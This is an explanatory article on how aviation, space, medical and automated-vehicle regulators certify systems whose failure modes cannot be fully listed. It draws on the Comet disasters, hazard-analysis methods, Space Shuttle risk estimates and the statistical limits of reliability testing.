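# How engineering fields certify systems whose failure modes cannot be exhaustively enumerated

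## What does a certificate claim, and why can the possible failures not all be listed?

Certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or a body acting for it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators make such decisions about airliners, medicines, medical software and, more recently, automated vehicles. In each field the applicant tries to work out what could go wrong, then produces evidence that each danger is rare or mild enough to accept. The list of dangers is never quite complete, because a complicated system can always suffer an unlisted failure, a kind that nobody had written down when the regulator approved it.

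The de Havilland Comet, a well-documented case, opened the world's first passenger jet service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold in a pressure difference of roughly 8¼ pounds per square inch, one and a half times the usual amount. A Comet broke up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. Another fell into the sea off Elba in January 1954 with 35 aboard, and a third near Naples that April with 21. The official cause at Calcutta has always been the storm the aircraft flew into, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The cause at Elba was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, in the pressure cabin. The wreckage near Naples lay too deep to salvage properly, and the British government said only that the same cause was "at least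 possible" there (Hansard, 1955).

### How a careful test missed the fatigue

De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin more severely than the rules required. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a cabin had to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ times its working pressure and not break below twice its working pressure. The company designed for 2½ times working pressure and tested to twice. Both de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which examined the aircraft, believed that a cabin undamaged at twice its working pressure would never fail from fatigue at working pressure. When expert opinion began to shift in 1952 and 1953, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front section of cabin it had already tested, and the skin cracked at a window corner after some 16,000 cycles. The Comet's intended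 life was 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made many more than 800.

After the Elba crash, a committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the Board listed six possible causes: vibration of the control surfaces, structural failure in gusts, faults in the flying controls, fatigue (chiefly of the wing), a defective window panel, and engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely. It discounted fatigue in the cabin because gusts load a wing far more often than pressurisation loads a cabin, and the manufacturer's engineers still trusted their test. Engineers then modified the fleet "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the Board's chairman told the minister. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and the Naples aircraft crashed sixteen days later.

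The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government laboratory, then put an entire Comet that had flown 1,230 times in a water tank and simulated further flights. After 1,830 simulated flights, its cabin split from the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900, so the question was why de Havilland's specimen had lasted so long.

The earlier strength test had made the specimen more durable than the aircraft it represented. At double pressure, the metal around the specimen's window corners had stretched permanently, which reduced the stress it carried in every later cycle at normal pressure. No production Comet had gone through this treatment. The court called this a partial explanation; the specimen also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which a real cabin did not. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that preloading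 might lengthen a specimen's life, but he thought the margin was wide enough to absorb the effect. The court found that conclusion reasonable at the time and blamed nobody.

A British requirement dating from 1948 had already listed the danger, stating that disastrous fatigue failure must be "extremely remote". But the test programme did not reproduce the condition that mattered, an unstretched window corner going through thousands of ordinary flights. More cycles on the same specimen could not have reproduced it, because that specimen's window corners had already been stretched. In 1956 the British authorities began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not previously been used for strength tests.

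### What the regulator asserts

A regulator that issues a certificate asserts something about a system, a use, an environment and a level of risk. The US rules for aircraft, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), illustrate this. The applicant submits a type design (drawings, materials, manufacturing processes) with test reports and calculations. The FAA issues a type certificate if it finds that the design meets the applicable requirements, or makes up for any shortfall in an equivalent way, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe "for the category in which certification is requested". If a design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, but this helps only when somebody has noticed that the novelty matters. De Havilland and the Board both knew that the Comet's cabin was unusual.

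Different bodies decide whether to certify, depending on the field and country. In Britain in 1952, the minister relied on the Air Registration Board, a company on which aircraft operators, manufacturers and insurers held seats. The manufacturers' own inspectors did most of the detailed checking under the Board's supervision. Health regulators have the corresponding role for medicines and medical devices.

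Intended use is the purpose, and the users, for which the regulator approves a product. For example, American regulators may approve a restricted-category aircraft for crop spraying if the applicant shows that it is safe under the limits set for that work. Such operating limits also define the environment that the approval covers. A bounded environment is a set of operating conditions described in advance, outside which the safety evidence does not apply. For automated vehicles and other machine-learning functions, engineers call the written description of those conditions the operational design domain. It might limit a vehicle to certain roads, in daylight, below a certain speed.

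Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as a risk below the level that society tolerates. A certificate therefore does not guarantee that nobody will be harmed. The tolerated level depends on context, so the same aircraft can be acceptable in military service and unacceptable as an airliner.

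A failure mode is a way that a system or part stops doing what is needed, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the Comet, the failure mode was cracking at a window corner, and the hazard was a pressurised cabin with a crack about to spread quickly. A hazard can also arise when no part is broken. For example, a vehicle's camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun.

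Regulators sometimes put numbers on tolerable risk. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects it to occur during the life of all aircraft of the type. The usual limit is one occurrence per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a goal of at most one accident from system failures per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

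The hundred is an assumption about the length of a list. If every listed condition just meets its target, the true accident rate is

100 × 10⁻⁹ + *u* = 10⁻⁷ + *u*,

where *u* is the combined rate of all the unlisted failures. Nothing in the calculation limits *u*. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours when the authorities grounded them in April 1954; if fatigue destroyed both the Elba and the Naples aircraft, that one cause was running at about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 800 times the modern allowance for every system failure together. (Aircraft structures come under separate rules today, so the comparison is one of scale only.) Nor can test flying settle the matter. American rules ask for at least 300 hours of it on an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, which is nowhere near enough to observe such rates.

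### Three kinds of ignorance

"Unknown" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

One kind of uncertainty is chance variation with known odds. Two cabins built to the same drawings will not last equally long, because sheet thickness and rivet holes vary slightly. From experience with highly stressed structures, the Farnborough engineers expected the longest-lived specimen to survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. Nobody can tell from a single test where in that range a specimen falls, but a designer can allow for the whole range. Dividing de Havilland's 16,000 cycles by nine gives a cautious life of about 1,800 flights, far short of the 10,000 the company had in mind. Even that limit would not have saved either aircraft, because both broke up sooner, so something besides chance variation contributed to the failures.

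Another kind of ignorance concerns a known quantity that someone has measured badly, which better instruments correct if someone decides to use them. De Havilland's engineers knew that stress would concentrate near the window corners. They calculated 28,000 pounds per square inch, an average over two or three inches of skin, and relied on tests instead of refining the figure. Gauges fitted at Farnborough after the tank failure led to an estimate of 43,000 at the edge of the window, in a metal that breaks at about 65,000. The court's technical assessors warned against comparing the two figures directly, since one is an average and the other a peak, but fatigue cracks start at the peak.

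The hardest failures to deal with are those nobody has thought of. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had planned for ruptures. They divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps to turn a running crack, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and let the pressure out gently. They also allowed for a 40-inch crack across two panels, because they expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. They had not foreseen that salt water seeping between bonded sheets, and the fatigue cracks that followed, could take off a large part of the roof at once. Downer calls such events epistemic accidents, meaning that they result from beliefs that were logical and well-founded but false. Pure examples are hard to find, because in hindsight somebody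 has usually worried about something similar. But in this case the engineers could not rely on a safety margin set for the ruptures they had listed, and no instrument would have helped them because they did not know what to measure.

Analysts of long-range policy use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or on their probabilities. With no agreed probabilities to average over, these analysts look for decisions that turn out tolerably under many different assumptions. Deep uncertainty tends to be visible because the experts disagree, but a possible failure can go unlisted even when they all agree. In March 1954, for example, the airline, the Air Registration Board and the minister's safety advisers all supported putting the Comet back into service.

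### Why the lists stay incomplete

The National Academies consider exhaustive identification of potential harms central to safety engineering. Engineers have systematic methods of hazard analysis for finding these harms, but three features of modern systems make it hard to find them all.

The first reason is that the environment is open. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) contrasts two kinds of automatic braking. In conventional software, the designer decides beforehand how the vehicle will respond to its radar and speed, and a reviewer can check those decisions line by line. A learned system's response is determined on the road, after certification. Testing is laborious but simple in principle when people understand the range of situations a system will meet, but on public roads they often do not. One remedy is to restrict the environment, for instance by confining automated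 vehicles to dry, sunny regions. Testing can then leave out snow, but nobody has evidence of what the vehicle would do in it, so safety depends on keeping the vehicle out of snow.

Even in a predictable environment, interactions between parts make the list of possible failures long. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, about 166 million triples and more than 8 trillion groups of five. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that with so many possible coincidences, some are bound to happen, even though engineers normally dismiss coincidences of many faults as too unlikely to matter. His leading example, which Downer retells, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several individually unremarkable faults coincided. Moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped the valves that fed the cooling system. The backup valves happened to be closed, and a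 hanging tag hid the light that would have revealed this. A relief valve also malfunctioned, and a faulty indicator misled the operators about it.

A small version of the same problem arose in the Comet inquiry. Witnesses called one kind of refuelling damage a remote risk because it required five events in succession, but the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report records that trouble from this cause had already occurred once. The FAA says its advisers warned in 1998 that methods suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated ones. It now also examines how carefully a manufacturer specifies, builds and checks such systems.

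The third difficulty is behaviour that a system learns from data. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, starts from the conventional definition of a correct program, in which condition φ holds when the program ends if condition ψ held when it started. Anyone who can write φ down can also work out what would violate it, and so what to test for. Developers of a classifier that recognises birds have gigabytes of labelled photographs, but nobody can write φ for it because nobody can write the specification of a hummingbird. Without φ, testers cannot derive a list of wrong behaviours and can report only how often the classifier was right on pictures held back from training.

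Some uses of machine learning avoid this difficulty. Engineers already know how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, so they can state what a learned version must do. Similarly, a simple monitor can check whether a learned autopilot has left its permitted area. Goodloe would start with these applications. The difficulty is greatest in perception, where engineers turned to learning because they could not write the requirements.

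### Three questions to ask of a practice

Since no list is complete, a certification practice has to be judged partly by how it fares when something is missing.

The one-in-a-billion calculation needs a complete list of failure conditions, because it counts only those that somebody has entered. Other practices depend less on such a list. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and certain escape slide failures from this kind of analysis because it considers evacuations too varied for anyone to assign probabilities. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

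A test can reveal a failure that nobody listed, but it may do so only after people have been harmed. The Farnborough engineers found the weakest point of the Comet's cabin without knowing in advance where it was, because they loaded the whole cabin repeatedly until it broke. The same test on an unused cabin in 1951 might well have exposed the problem before any passenger boarded, but it took place in June 1954, after 56 people had died in crashes off Elba and Naples.

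Some design features can limit the harm from a failure that nobody listed. The Comet's designers had relied on a calculated safe life, a period in which the structure was not supposed to crack. Boeing and other manufacturers of the time gave their jets alternative load paths and ways of stopping a crack, which can work whatever started it. The straps in the Aloha 737 were one such feature. They protected against a cause nobody had listed, but only up to the size of rupture that the designers had imagined.

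## How complete are the hazard lists that engineers draw up?

Engineers use systematic methods of hazard analysis so that their lists depend less on who takes part. Standards in many fields, such as ISO 14971 for medical devices, require manufacturers to carry out this analysis. Four methods are in wide use: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Each has a different starting point, which strongly influences what a team finds.

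### How the methods work

In FMEA, a team divides the system into components, lists the ways each one could fail, and traces each failure upwards to its effect on the whole. Hospitals have borrowed the method and apply it to the steps of a patient's care. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examines a hospital version in which the team scores each failure, usually out of 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a priority number. The multiplication is dubious because the scores are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If two failures are equally hard to detect, one with severity 3 and probability 8 gets the same priority as one with severity 8 and probability 3, although the rarer one does far more harm when it happens.

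In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one bad outcome, asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at basic failures whose rates are known. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes that must all occur together and adds the probabilities of causes that are each enough on their own. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

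HAZOP, which came out of the chemical industry, starts from what the designers intended, such as a steady flow of coolant through a pipe. The team applies guide words to this intention to identify possible deviations, such as no flow, more flow, less flow or reverse flow, and looks for the causes and consequences of each. This can reveal that an operator might open a valve too far as well as that a valve might break, but the team can only look for deviations from an intention that somebody has stated.

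STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, describes four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as control loops, in which a controller (a person, computer or organisation) gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out why a controller might do any of these things, for instance because its feedback is wrong.

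### One interlock, analysed twice

Thrust reversers redirect a jet engine's exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after touchdown. They are dangerous in flight, so aircraft have an interlock that keeps them shut until the wheels are on the ground. Consider a simplified interlock that opens the reversers only if the pilot pulls a lever and switches on both main landing-gear legs register the aircraft's weight. (The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.)

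A fault tree for "reversers open in flight" has three branches, all of which must occur. The pilot pulls the lever by mistake on one flight in 10,000, and each switch sticks in the "on ground" position equally often. The result is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹² per flight.

The multiplication is valid only if the three events are independent. Suppose that once in a million flights a mechanic's mistake leaves both switches in the wrong position. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. The probability is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times higher, and an analyst who overlooked the mechanic's mistake would not know that the original estimate was too low.

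The opposite danger is that the reversers stay shut after landing, which any single failure would cause. If each switch sticks in the "in air" position with probability 10⁻⁴ and the mechanism jams with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, the tree gives a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about one landing in 4,500.

An STPA team would ask why the interlock might block the command "open the reversers" on the runway. One possible cause is a stuck switch, as in the tree. Another is a gentle touchdown in a crosswind, when one leg is not yet carrying enough weight to close its switch even though every part is working. If this happens on one landing in 1,000, the true rate is 1.22 × 10⁻³, more than five times the figure from the tree.

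The *STPA Handbook* describes a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012. The weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

STPA also has gaps. It gives no probabilities, which the designer of this interlock needs because requiring weight on both legs makes the interlock less likely to allow an opening in flight but more likely to refuse one on the runway. STPA prompts the team to ask when the interlock could wrongly refuse, but the soft landing gets onto the list only if somebody on the team knows that landings can be that soft.

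Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software, at lower cost. This claim comes from STPA's own developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on the method. Even if a method finds more scenarios than other methods do, it can still miss many.

### When two teams analyse the same system

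Nobody has a complete list of hazards to check a team's work against, so researchers test completeness indirectly. One way is to have two teams analyze the same system separately and then compare their lists. If both lists are nearly complete, they should be nearly identical.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the risks that two teams listed for the same London service, which monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked from the same diagram of the service's work. One team spent six hours on a health-care version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, a form of guided brainstorming, and listed 61. Only 16 of the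 72 risks had a full match on the other list, and another 14 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious had a full match.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks escaped both teams. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of the next catch carries marks. If two teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ risks, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

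*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If a partial match counts as half, the teams had about 23 risks in common, so the estimated total is *N* ≈ 61 × 72 / 23 ≈ 191. Potts and colleagues used a slightly refined formula and got 190. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither team found.

This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, and the same facilitators ran both sessions, so the true total may well be higher. However, the lists probably differ partly because the teams used different methods and had different amounts of time. The researchers also had to judge which entries matched, and at first they agreed only moderately.

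The estimate also leaves out hazards outside the diagram, which covered only work under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks when patients moved from one service to another, and both lists largely omitted them. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood. The FMEA team raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it did not fit the format.

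Teams that use the same method can also identify different failures. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shebl's group in which two teams applied FMEA to the same process. The teams mapped the process similarly but identified few failures in common.

Another test is to compare a list with real incidents. Shebl and colleagues took the failures that two FMEA teams at English teaching hospitals had listed for the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and checked them against the hospitals' incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the problem that staff reported most often. The researchers recruited the teams in 2009, so the teams had overlooked a problem already in their own hospitals' records.

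These are small studies of hospital staff with limited time, and an aircraft manufacturer puts far more work into its analyses. But they suggest that when a hazard is missing from the list, somebody in the organisation often knows about it, and either is not on the team or considers it outside the scope.

### The Space Shuttle

For large engineered systems, the best evidence comes from comparing the predicted risk with what happened later. The *STPA Handbook* mentions an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. NASA has made a much fuller comparison for the Space Shuttle, which flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews.

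When flights began, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight and engineers put it closer to 1 in 100, according to a newspaper report quoted by Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. Accounts of the official figure differ. A NASA director of Shuttle operations gave it as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collect the formal estimates:

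| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement, by the contractor J. H. Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Failure data added to the Wiggins approach, by R. K. Weatherwax | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house analysis, of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar analysis, without integrating the Shuttle's elements | 1 in 234 |
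| 2003–2010 | Full analyses after the second accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA then applied its final risk model to earlier stages of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk at those stages using what was learned from 30 years of flights, including both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. The newspaper report gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which ended in the Challenger disaster of January 1986.

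These retrospective figures are also estimates. If the newspaper's version is right, the Shuttle had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a disaster, as it did. The crews may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early risk. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight is much harder to defend, because it would have made the chance of any loss in the first 25 flights 1 in 4,000.

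Both accidents came from known hazards. On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a booster rocket and burned into the external fuel tank. On Columbia, in 2003, insulating foam from the tank punctured the leading edge of a wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown. They blame overconfidence after a run of successful flights and poor validation, such as a model of foam damage that nobody had checked over the full range of flight conditions. In both accidents, one subsystem also damaged another, which tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal.

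In 1983, Weatherwax used failure data to estimate the Shuttle's risk and came within a factor of three of the retrospective figure for the first flight. The managers' estimate was off by a factor of more than 8,000. Weatherwax's result is evidence against the claim by John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody was dealing with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. It then rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, as a federal directive required, and more debris unexpectedly began to hit the orbiter. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 per cent.

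### A margin for what the list leaves out

Just before Challenger's last flight, Benjamin and colleagues calculate, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted. They propose that NASA plan for such gaps, just as projects hold reserves of money and mass. Their guidance, which they also wrote into NASA's handbook on system safety, adds a margin for "unknown and underappreciated" risks to the calculated one:

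total risk = calculated risk × (1 + *M*).

The agency sets a limit on total risk and works backwards. If the limit for a new spacecraft is 1 in 100 and *M* is 4, its designers must show a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500. The value of *M* depends on how new the technology is and how the organisation behaves:

| *M* | Kind of project | Historical basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
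| about 1 | New system with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket |
| about 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety; or new technology and significant time pressure, but safety first | Atlas rocket; the Shuttle, had it started with its later improvements |
| about 4 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and a hierarchical management | Shuttle as flown |
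| up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety and technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

The main justification is that new systems have repeatedly done worse than mature ones. Across the launch systems the paper tabulates, about 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches. Reactor cores have melted about four times as often as a 1975 study predicted. For rockets, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each fault after it appeared.

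The paper uses a multiple rather than a fixed addition because a good repair often protects against more than the accident that prompted it. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began to photograph the orbiter's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from meteoroids. An organisation that works this way reduces its listed and unlisted risks together. This argument for a multiple fails if engineers fix only the exact fault that caused the last accident.

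The calculation for airliners put no limit on *u*, the combined rate of the unlisted failures. The margin gives a crude estimate of *u*, based on a handful of rockets, and the Shuttle's ratio comes from a model rather than a count of accidents. The value of 1 for the best-run new projects is cautious, since the study's own analysis of Delta implies almost no unlisted risk. The table also relies on managers to be candid, and those who put the schedule ahead of safety are unlikely to say so. The projects that most need a large margin may well claim a small one. A margin also doesn't help find the missing hazards. It makes designers reduce the known risks in the hope that the total will then be tolerable.

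### When nothing is broken

Engineers use both FMEA and fault trees to look for things that break, but conventional software was already causing accidents in which nothing broke. NASA's Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its descent and sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Once engineers understood the problem, they could state the missing requirement in a sentence.

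People often cannot say what a machine-learning system has learned to rely on. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could list "mistakes a dog for a bear", but that entry would not identify the snow or any other shortcuts the system had learned.

Fault trees also need a failure rate for each basic event, which is hard to supply for a learned component. A switch fails at roughly the same rate across aircraft of the same type, but a learned classifier's error rate depends on its input. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more mistakes at a hospital for military veterans, where the patients differ. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. Errors can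 also coincide, as when two cameras running similar models miss the same pedestrian for the same reason. Multiplying their error rates would then badly understate the chance that both fail.

STPA is a better fit because the causes it covers include a controller's mistaken picture of the world, whether or not a part has failed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, also covers harm from functions that have not broken down. An analyst can write "the car does not brake because its vision system has not recognised the object ahead", and then require the car to slow down whenever recognition is uncertain. The National Academies recommend this kind of caution. They keep hazard analysis as the first step in building a system with learned parts, but add that a system on open roads must detect unfamiliar objects, and that its developers must keep collecting data on them and retraining it. Detection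 will be imperfect, because a model may never have learned to represent the feature that makes a new object unusual.

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes another approach, in which analysts set bounds on what the learned part may do and show that any behaviour within them is safe. They need not list the model's mistakes, but the proof depends on assumptions about the surroundings that are hard to check and may stop being true. Researchers have also begun to adapt fault trees and STPA to AI models more broadly, with methods that allow for causes that tend to occur together. These adaptations still cannot offer firm guarantees, because researchers understand so little about how the models work inside.

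### Why engineers still make lists

An incomplete list still lets engineers remove the failures that are on it, and making one need not take long. The two teams at the warfarin service spent a total of 40 person-hours and found about 110 risks. The what-if team needed only two hours to find nearly 40 risks that the FMEA team had not listed. Even so, busy organisations may not find the time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 topics for analysis, completed eight, and dropped seven because participants were too busy.

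The Delta rocket shows how much engineers can gain by working through known failures. Its predecessor, Thor, failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's designers replaced the unreliable components, and by Delta's first flight they had removed most of the causes of Thor's early failures.

NASA designed the Shuttle without risk analysis, on the assumption that good engineering would make it safe. Jones (2018) argues that this made the vehicle unnecessarily dangerous and led to both disasters. Nobody can test that claim, because NASA never built a Shuttle designed with risk analysis. An earlier analysis might have led to a different design, but a hazard list alone would not have saved either crew, because engineers already knew about the problems with the O-rings and the foam.

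## How much can testing show about failures nobody has seen?

A team that runs a system in realistic conditions and counts its failures will include those missing from the hazard list, as long as somebody notices them. A long record of tests can therefore put an upper bound on *u*, the combined rate of all the unlisted failures, which the one-in-a-billion calculation for airliners left undetermined. The main questions are how long the record must be and how closely the tests must match real use.

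### A run of tests with no failures

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians who see such a run reject any value of *p* that would have made it less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

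*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a system passes a series of independent tests without failing, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability is about 3 divided by the number of tests. This rule of three covers failures of every kind, including those nobody has foreseen, but the limit falls slowly as tests accumulate. At that confidence level, 300 hours of faultless test flying can show only that an aircraft fails less than about once in 100 hours. For the Space Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger disaster, the exact formula gives a limit of about 1 in 8.5, so the record could not rule out even the risk of 1 in 9 later reported for the earliest flights.

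An aircraft type would need to fly about 3 billion hours without a failure to support a claim of one failure per billion hours. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. That fleet would log about 10 million hours before it retired, or one three-hundredth of the hours needed.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the same reasoning would require about 435 million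 miles. The developer also couldn't change the software during the test, because miles driven by an old version are not trials of the new one.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did this kind of calculation for flight software at NASA. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. For a system that only just meets the target, they worked out how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

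| Units on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten such systems. A reliable estimate also requires more than one failure, so testing would take even longer.

Testing can demonstrate more modest targets. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at failure rates of about 10⁻⁴, which by the rule of three takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers have assessed a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. Because such software acts only when something goes wrong at the plant, testers can simulate many lifetimes of demands in a laboratory. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. They doubt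 that many real-time systems allow such a saving. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check whether every answer was right.

### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

When a program fails in testing, developers usually fix the bug and test again, and the next bug tends to take longer to appear. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend to predict how reliable the latest version is with less testing.

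Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program, A1, had these failure probabilities per input at six successive stages of repair: 0.98, 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each repair makes failure about four times less likely. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If this trend continued, A1 would reach that probability once its developers had fixed 23 bugs.

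But testers have to find the 23rd bug before they can fix it. The model predicts that the bug will appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Finding the last bug would therefore take about as long as the test that the model was supposed to replace.

This calculation also assumes that the trend continues, and A1's figures give reason to doubt that. The last three repairs together made failure only 3.4 times less likely, while the trend line implies a factor of about 70. At the sixth stage, the program failed roughly three times as often as the line predicts. The early repairs removed bugs that almost any input would trigger, so we can infer little from them about how quickly later repairs will remove the obscure ones.

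Developers might hope to combine several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, but the programs may fail on the same inputs.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually has evidence about a system beyond its test results. The developers may have built similar systems that worked well, or experts may have analysed parts of the code. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with the test results. The assessor first uses the other evidence to judge how plausible each possible failure rate is, and these plausibilities are called the prior. After the tests, the assessor multiplies each plausibility by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced those results, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

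Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how far this could go in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor starts with every failure rate equally plausible and then sees *t* hours without a failure. The chance of a further *s* hours without one works out as

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

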